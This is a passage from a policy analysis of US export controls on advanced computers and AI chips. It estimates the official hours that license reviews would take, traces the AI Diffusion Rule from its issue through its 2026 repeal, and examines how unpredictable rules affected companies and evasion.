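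In return, the government gave up its chance to examine buyers before a sale. China acquired 77 computers above 2,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and September 1997, all without an individual license. Other machines reached Russian weapons laboratories. Reviewing the 77 Chinese sales at 16 hours each would have taken about 1,200 hours, less than one official's working year. Even at 100 hours each, the reviews would have taken about four officials one year.

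Officials do not seem to have used the time they saved to study the risks. The Energy Department finished assessing how such computers could help foreign nuclear weapons programs in June 1998, more than two years after the limits rose. It concluded that programs in China, India and Pakistan in particular could benefit.

### Reviewer hours for chips and training runs

In its January 2026 rule on chips for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of applicants' time filling in forms. That is 17 minutes per application, less than the bureau's estimate for the standard form alone. The 28.3 hours exclude the time officials spend reading the applications.

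The work behind the nine certifications takes far longer than seventeen minutes. For example, if the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the relevant parts.

The government has not published an estimate of the reviewers' time. The one below uses assumed hours for a careful review of a large order:

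| Task for one chip application | Assumed hours |
|---|---|
| Check the chip's specifications, the laboratory's certificate and the 50% cap | 6 |
| Check American supply and foundry capacity | 20 |
| Investigate the buyer's owners and military ties | 40 |
| Screen 50 remote users | 50 |
| Assess the buyer's customer screening and building security | 24 |
| Separate reviews by Defense, State and Energy | 90 |
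| Settle disagreements and write conditions | 30 |
| Inspect after delivery and read the buyer's reports | 40 |
| **Total** | **300** |

100 applications would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 full-time staff across the four departments if each works 1,800 hours a year. If the assumptions are wrong by a factor of two, the number of staff could be anywhere from 8 to 33. At 10 hours per application, one person could handle all 100 in less than a year, but 10 hours is probably only enough to read the documents.

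The Bureau of Industry and Security's new license requirements of November 2026 added to this work. Every additional 100 applications of similar difficulty would require another 17 people.

A review of a training run would take longer, again with assumed hours:

| Task for one training run | Assumed hours |
|---|---|
| Check the planned compute and methods | 200 |
| Examine the safety case | 800 |
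| Inspect security | 600 |
| Test an earlier or partly trained model | 1,600 |
| Monitor the run | 800 |
| **Total** | **4,000** |

Ten licensing reviews a year would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 people. A fixed ceiling on training compute might need six specialists to keep it current and one auditor to check developers' figures. Licensing would therefore need 15 more people, who would cost about $7 million a year at $250 an hour. Finding them would be harder than paying them, because the people best able to examine a frontier model can earn far more by building one.

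### Reviewing a buyer once

Governments can save effort by approving a buyer instead of each sale. Under the validated end-user program, BIS and the other departments examine a foreign company in advance. If they approve the company, exporters can send it specified products without individual licenses, and it agrees to keep records and allow inspections. The program began in 2007, and BIS extended it to data centers in 2024.

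One careful review of a company can replace hundreds of quick ones, which suits a large company that buys similar goods every month. But officials no longer see each order, so they may not notice when the company changes its owners, customers or plans. Officials can withdraw a company's approved status, as BIS did for three companies in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *Bureau of Industry and Security Final Rule Focuses on Advanced-Node Integrated Circuit*).

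In September 2025 BIS also revoked the status of foreign-owned chip factories in China. The bureau called the arrangement a loophole and says it now controls the factories' capacity and level of technology. It expected to receive about 1,000 more license applications a year as a result. Even at 10 hours each, reviewing them would take five or six full-time staff.

Exempting a whole country saves more work but gives up more control. According to Warren's letter, BIS changed the status of the United Arab Emirates in 2026 so that G42, an Emirati AI company, could get advanced chips without licenses, despite reported concerns about diversion to China. The November 2026 rule's exemption for American companies in countries such as Malaysia is narrower, and it still requires reports that someone has to read.

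Small-quantity exceptions exempt orders from licensing when they are unlikely to matter much individually. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let most buyers receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a license, so officials could have concentrated on large data centers. But buyers can split their orders to stay under such a limit. Unless somebody records what each buyer purchases and who owns it, the exception saves reviewers' time mainly by letting large purchases go unreviewed.

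### Whether money or AI would change the comparison

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to increase the bureau's enforcement staff from 299 positions to 669 and its officers abroad from 25 to 65. The licensing unit would gain 38 positions for engineers and technical experts, but they would mainly support enforcement cases. An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq points out that Kessler's statement does not address expanding licensing or guidance for exporters.

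More investigators would help enforce both licensing and thresholds but would do little to shorten the queue of license applications. Budgets are also unreliable. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had provided to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a tenth of the bureau's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

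AI tools could make a larger difference to licensing, because much of a review is reading documents and comparing names. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in June 2026 that AI was shortening its reviews by months (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on descriptions of British research projects and found that the models were useful for early screening but still needed human oversight. Both models are now far behind the best available, so the result probably understates what AI can do today.

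In the chip example, 230 of the 300 hours go to tasks that are mostly reading and cross-checking. If AI cut those hours by three-quarters, a review would take about 128 hours, and 100 applications would need seven people instead of 17. A saving of that size could make licensing cheaper than the fixed limit in the earlier example of 5,000 small shipments, where the cost of a review has to fall 57%, from $10,000 to just under $4,300. Reviewing frequent, routine cases individually would then be affordable, which weakens Kaplow's argument for rules in such cases.

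Applicants can also use AI to write convincing business plans and security policies for companies that barely exist. Software that reads only those documents may approve a front company faster than an official would. Someone usually has to visit a buyer's office to find out that it is empty, so the 40 extra officers abroad might improve decisions more than reading applications faster would.

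## How far companies and governments can predict the outcome

More reviewers can shorten the wait for a license, but a company choosing a site for a data center needs to know before it applies whether it will get one. In the first section's example of a pure threshold regime, the buyer could calculate a year ahead that it would be allowed to buy at most 1,263 chips. That calculation is reliable only if the limit stays the same for the year and the government applies it as written.

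The company can therefore tell from a published threshold whether the law allows its order today, but it must still predict whether the law will allow the order when the building is ready and whether officials will enforce the law.

A fixed limit that the government revises every year or two can be a worse basis for planning than licensing officials who follow a steady policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer needs its chips in two years and that officials approve 70% of orders like this one. A fixed limit allows the order today, but the government may change the limit in a way that blocks it. If the chance of getting through each year without such a change is p, the buyer's chance of getting the chips under the limit is p × p, which exceeds 70% only if p is above about 84%.

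### What the AI Diffusion Rule promised

The most ambitious attempt to control AI chips with fixed numbers came in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export the fastest AI chips to any country, but eased the requirement for some buyers depending on where they were based.

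| Group | Members | Treatment of the fastest chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | No license for companies based there, if the buyer makes certain certifications |
| Most of the world | Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and many others | Presumption of approval until the country reaches its allocation, then denial |
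| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia and Iran, among others | Presumption of denial |

Each country in the middle group had a default allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 50,000 H100s

At 40% utilization, a single cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. A government could get up to twice the allocation by giving the United States security assurances. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year needed no license.

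Operators of large data centers could apply for one of two authorizations. Companies from partner countries could build almost anywhere, but could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner group and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies from the middle group could get an authorization for a single country, with a limit that rose on a published schedule from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose the limits in this schedule to keep clusters built under them about a year behind those that would train the most advanced models.

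The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Exporting the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations required a license, and BIS would presume denial for destinations outside the partner group. The control exempted published models and any unpublished model less capable than the best published one. The second exemption would have kept the control from going out of date, but it made the outcome harder to predict, because whether a developer needed a license depended on what its competitors published.

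BIS gave several reasons for such broad controls. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that required no license, and anyone who stole a model's weights could copy them anywhere. Spreading the technology in stages would also give governments time to understand each generation of models before it reached everyone.

BIS cited its legal duty to make rules "transparent, predictable, and timely", gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply, and published three years of limits. Even so, an applicant in the middle group could not be sure how much of a country's allocation remained, because that depended on the licenses BIS had already issued to other buyers there. A company planning for 2027 had to guess how much its competitors would take first. BIS promised to publish running totals, but these would have helped only with current orders.

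### Objections from industry and partner countries

Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China for their AI infrastructure. Both companies stood to lose sales, but the warning could still be right.

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the partner group. The European Commission objected that the rule treated some members as less trustworthy than others, although goods move freely between them. A German company could get chips without a license, while a Polish company had to compete for a share of the 50,000 chips allotted to its country.

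The Trump administration accepted much of this criticism. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

### Eighteen months without a replacement

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement left it unclear whether Commerce had already rescinded the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the web version said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. Commerce later explained that it had only begun the process, so the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

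Companies then had to guess what would replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists possibilities including stricter worldwide licensing, controls aimed at Southeast Asia, and separate deals with individual governments. BIS sent a draft for White House review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, the draft had new tiers based on planned computing capacity, and the lowest tier covered shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

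In May 2026, in response to a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO decided that the policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. By this reasoning, the Diffusion Rule was legally in effect but unenforced, and the non-enforcement policy could not formally take effect. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical change, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

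BIS formally repealed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and still applies US controls worldwide to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

If a Malaysian-owned company had wanted 5,000 H100s for local customers during this period, its order would have come to about 79 million TPP, a tenth of Malaysia's default allocation.

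| Date | What the company could expect |
|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | No license needed |
| January 2025 | A license needed from May, with approval likely while the allocation lasted |
| May 2025 | No enforcement, and a replacement rule at an unknown date |
| March 2026 | A draft replacement withdrawn |
| November 2026 | A license needed, because BIS considers Malaysia a diversion risk |

On any one of these dates, the company could find out fairly easily whether it could buy the chips. But it could not have based a two-year plan on the answer, even though the January 2025 rule contained figures for three years.

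### Whether Chinese-owned buyers abroad needed a license

A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia had a harder problem, because it could not be sure even what the current rules were. In November 2023 BIS began requiring a license to export AI chips to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever they were. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the fastest chips only, into the paragraph containing its new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule without explaining whether the older requirement still applied to those chips.

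Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* describes the resulting question of whether the license requirement for the fastest AI chips had lapsed. The requirement for slower chips had stayed in its original place, so nobody doubted that it still applied. If the requirement for the fastest chips had lapsed, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would have faced fewer restrictions on Nvidia's best products than on its weaker ones. A literal reader of the documents could have reached that conclusion, although no official would have designed such a policy.

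On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. BIS responded two days later, on Sunday. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the bureau was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. The bureau reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the policy of not enforcing that rule had never covered it.

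Officials disagreed about whether this changed anything. Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that some in the administration believed such sales had been legal until that Sunday. A BIS official insisted there had never been a gap and that anyone who shipped without a license had broken the law. The memo claimed, without evidence, that BIS had told one company in writing that it needed no license. The official denied this but, when asked about other written messages, said the bureau was reviewing its records.

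Saif Khan, who worked on both rules under Biden, made a similar argument about foundries. He said BIS had weakened its checks on them by no longer enforcing the Diffusion Rule, which gave those checks part of their legal basis. That could have let TSMC make advanced chips for a company like Tencent. BIS denied this as well.

BIS has a reasonable legal case. If GAO is right that the Diffusion Rule was still in effect, the law required a license for these sales throughout, and the only question was whether BIS had promised not to enforce the requirement. But the May 2025 announcement did not say that the enforcement pause excluded Chinese-owned buyers, so companies could not have learned this from it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the pause was narrower than some in the industry may have assumed.

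The guidance also left exporters with more legal risk than they had in 2023. Hogan Lovells explains that the original requirement applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" of the buyer's Chinese parent, while the relocated one imposes strict liability, so an exporter can violate it through an honest mistake about who owns a buyer. Data centers that already had such chips could keep using them "until further notice" if they were "bona fide operators", a term BIS did not define.

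### How predictable licensing has been

Licensing can be very predictable when the policy is strict. From October 2022 until January 2026, a company that wanted to sell a top AI chip to China could expect a refusal, even while BIS rewrote the technical limits. The policy then changed abruptly. Mayer Brown describes the new policy as essentially codifying what the Trump administration had said on social media the month before.

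Case-by-case review is harder to predict because officials keep their earlier decisions confidential. Lawyers can read past court judgments to advise their clients, but an exporter knows only the results of its own applications and what it hears from others.

Leaks sometimes give companies information that officials have not published. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported on March 2 that officials were discussing such a limit and that equivalent AMD chips would count toward it. This makes it much more likely that the repeated approvals for exactly 75,000 chips came from a quota. But the report was a poor guide to how officials would apply the quota. ByteDance and Tencent, including their subsidiaries, each received approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD, so officials must have either dropped the combined count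 or treated the subsidiaries as separate buyers. A company that relied on the report might have requested only half the chips it could have received.

Officials can make their judgment easier to predict by publishing how they reach it. BIS's 2009 opinion that the export regulations did not cover remote computing lasted almost 18 years, far longer than any numerical limit on AI chips, before the November 2026 rule narrowed it. The Diffusion Rule likewise explained that officials reviewing notices for slower chips bound for China would look at the buyer's military ties, the size of any data center, and whether a chip had a TPP above 2,800 or memory bandwidth above 1,000 GB/s.

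### Letters to single companies

BIS can also tell one company by letter that a particular product now needs a license. A letter takes effect without a public rule, so it's the bureau's fastest tool and the hardest for others to anticipate. BIS used letters for the A100 in 2022 and the H20 in 2025.

A letter can give its recipient more certainty than everyone else has. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already imposed a license requirement on Nvidia by letter. Hawkins reports that Nvidia and AMD each faced company-specific controls on sales to Chinese customers anywhere. During the year of confusion, they therefore knew that they needed licenses. The doubt was about the companies that build their chips into servers, which is how most buyers get them. The same chip could need a license when Nvidia shipped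 it directly but perhaps not when a server maker did.

### Effects on investment, stockpiling and choice of supplier

Companies that expect a gap in the rules to close have a reason to buy quickly. Asia Times reports that many Chinese firms rushed to fit out data centers in Singapore and Malaysia and fill them with Nvidia chips. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* cites one industry source who estimated the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) says orders from Southeast Asia surged over the year.

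This evidence is weak because the estimate comes from a single anonymous source and orders would have risen anyway during a worldwide boom in data centers. Hawkins found it unclear whether any sales had used the gap, and Nvidia said that its partners had always acted as though the gap did not exist. Some companies kept applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. If others shipped without applying, the least careful sellers benefited from the confusion.

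The Diffusion Rule had created a smaller incentive to stockpile. Buyers had four months before they had to comply, and purchases in that time counted toward their country's allocation. A company that ordered early could leave less of the allocation for its rivals.

It is even harder to show that unpredictable American rules have driven buyers to other suppliers. By October 2025 the Chinese government was discouraging companies from using the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington had approved, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025). Fear of another sudden ban could explain this, but so could China's desire to build up its own chip industry. Malaysian or Polish buyers would be a better test because their governments don't steer them toward Chinese chips, but no published figures show them switching.

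Investors can cope with a suspension more easily if it has an end date. In September 2025 BIS applied its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates as well. It suspended that rule in November for one year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. Companies could read exactly what BIS had suspended and until when, which they could not do with the Diffusion Rule, though a two-month extension is little help to someone planning a factory.

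### When uncertainty helps the regulator

A designer who knows exactly where a limit lies can build a product just below it. Uncertainty about how officials will respond makes this riskier. Nvidia kept the H20 just below the point where it would have had to notify BIS, although the main limit was twice as high. It probably did so to avoid leaving the decision to officials. If so, their discretion held the chip's speed down more than the main limit did.

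The Bureau of Industry and Security uses uncertainty more openly in its November 2026 rule. It warns countries that tolerate evasion to expect "a range of consequences", which could include import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A government that hosts questionable data centers can't calculate how much evasion Washington will accept, so it has some reason to keep evasion well below that limit.

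Uncertainty also affects honest companies, which may turn down lawful sales to be safe. They will lose fewer of these sales if officials limit the uncertainty to products and buyers near the threshold and give everyone else a clear answer. Uncertainty also deters companies only if they fear that officials will be stricter than the text of the rule. From May 2025 to May 2026, it was unclear whether BIS would enforce its own requirement at all, which gave companies looking for a way around the controls more reason to try.
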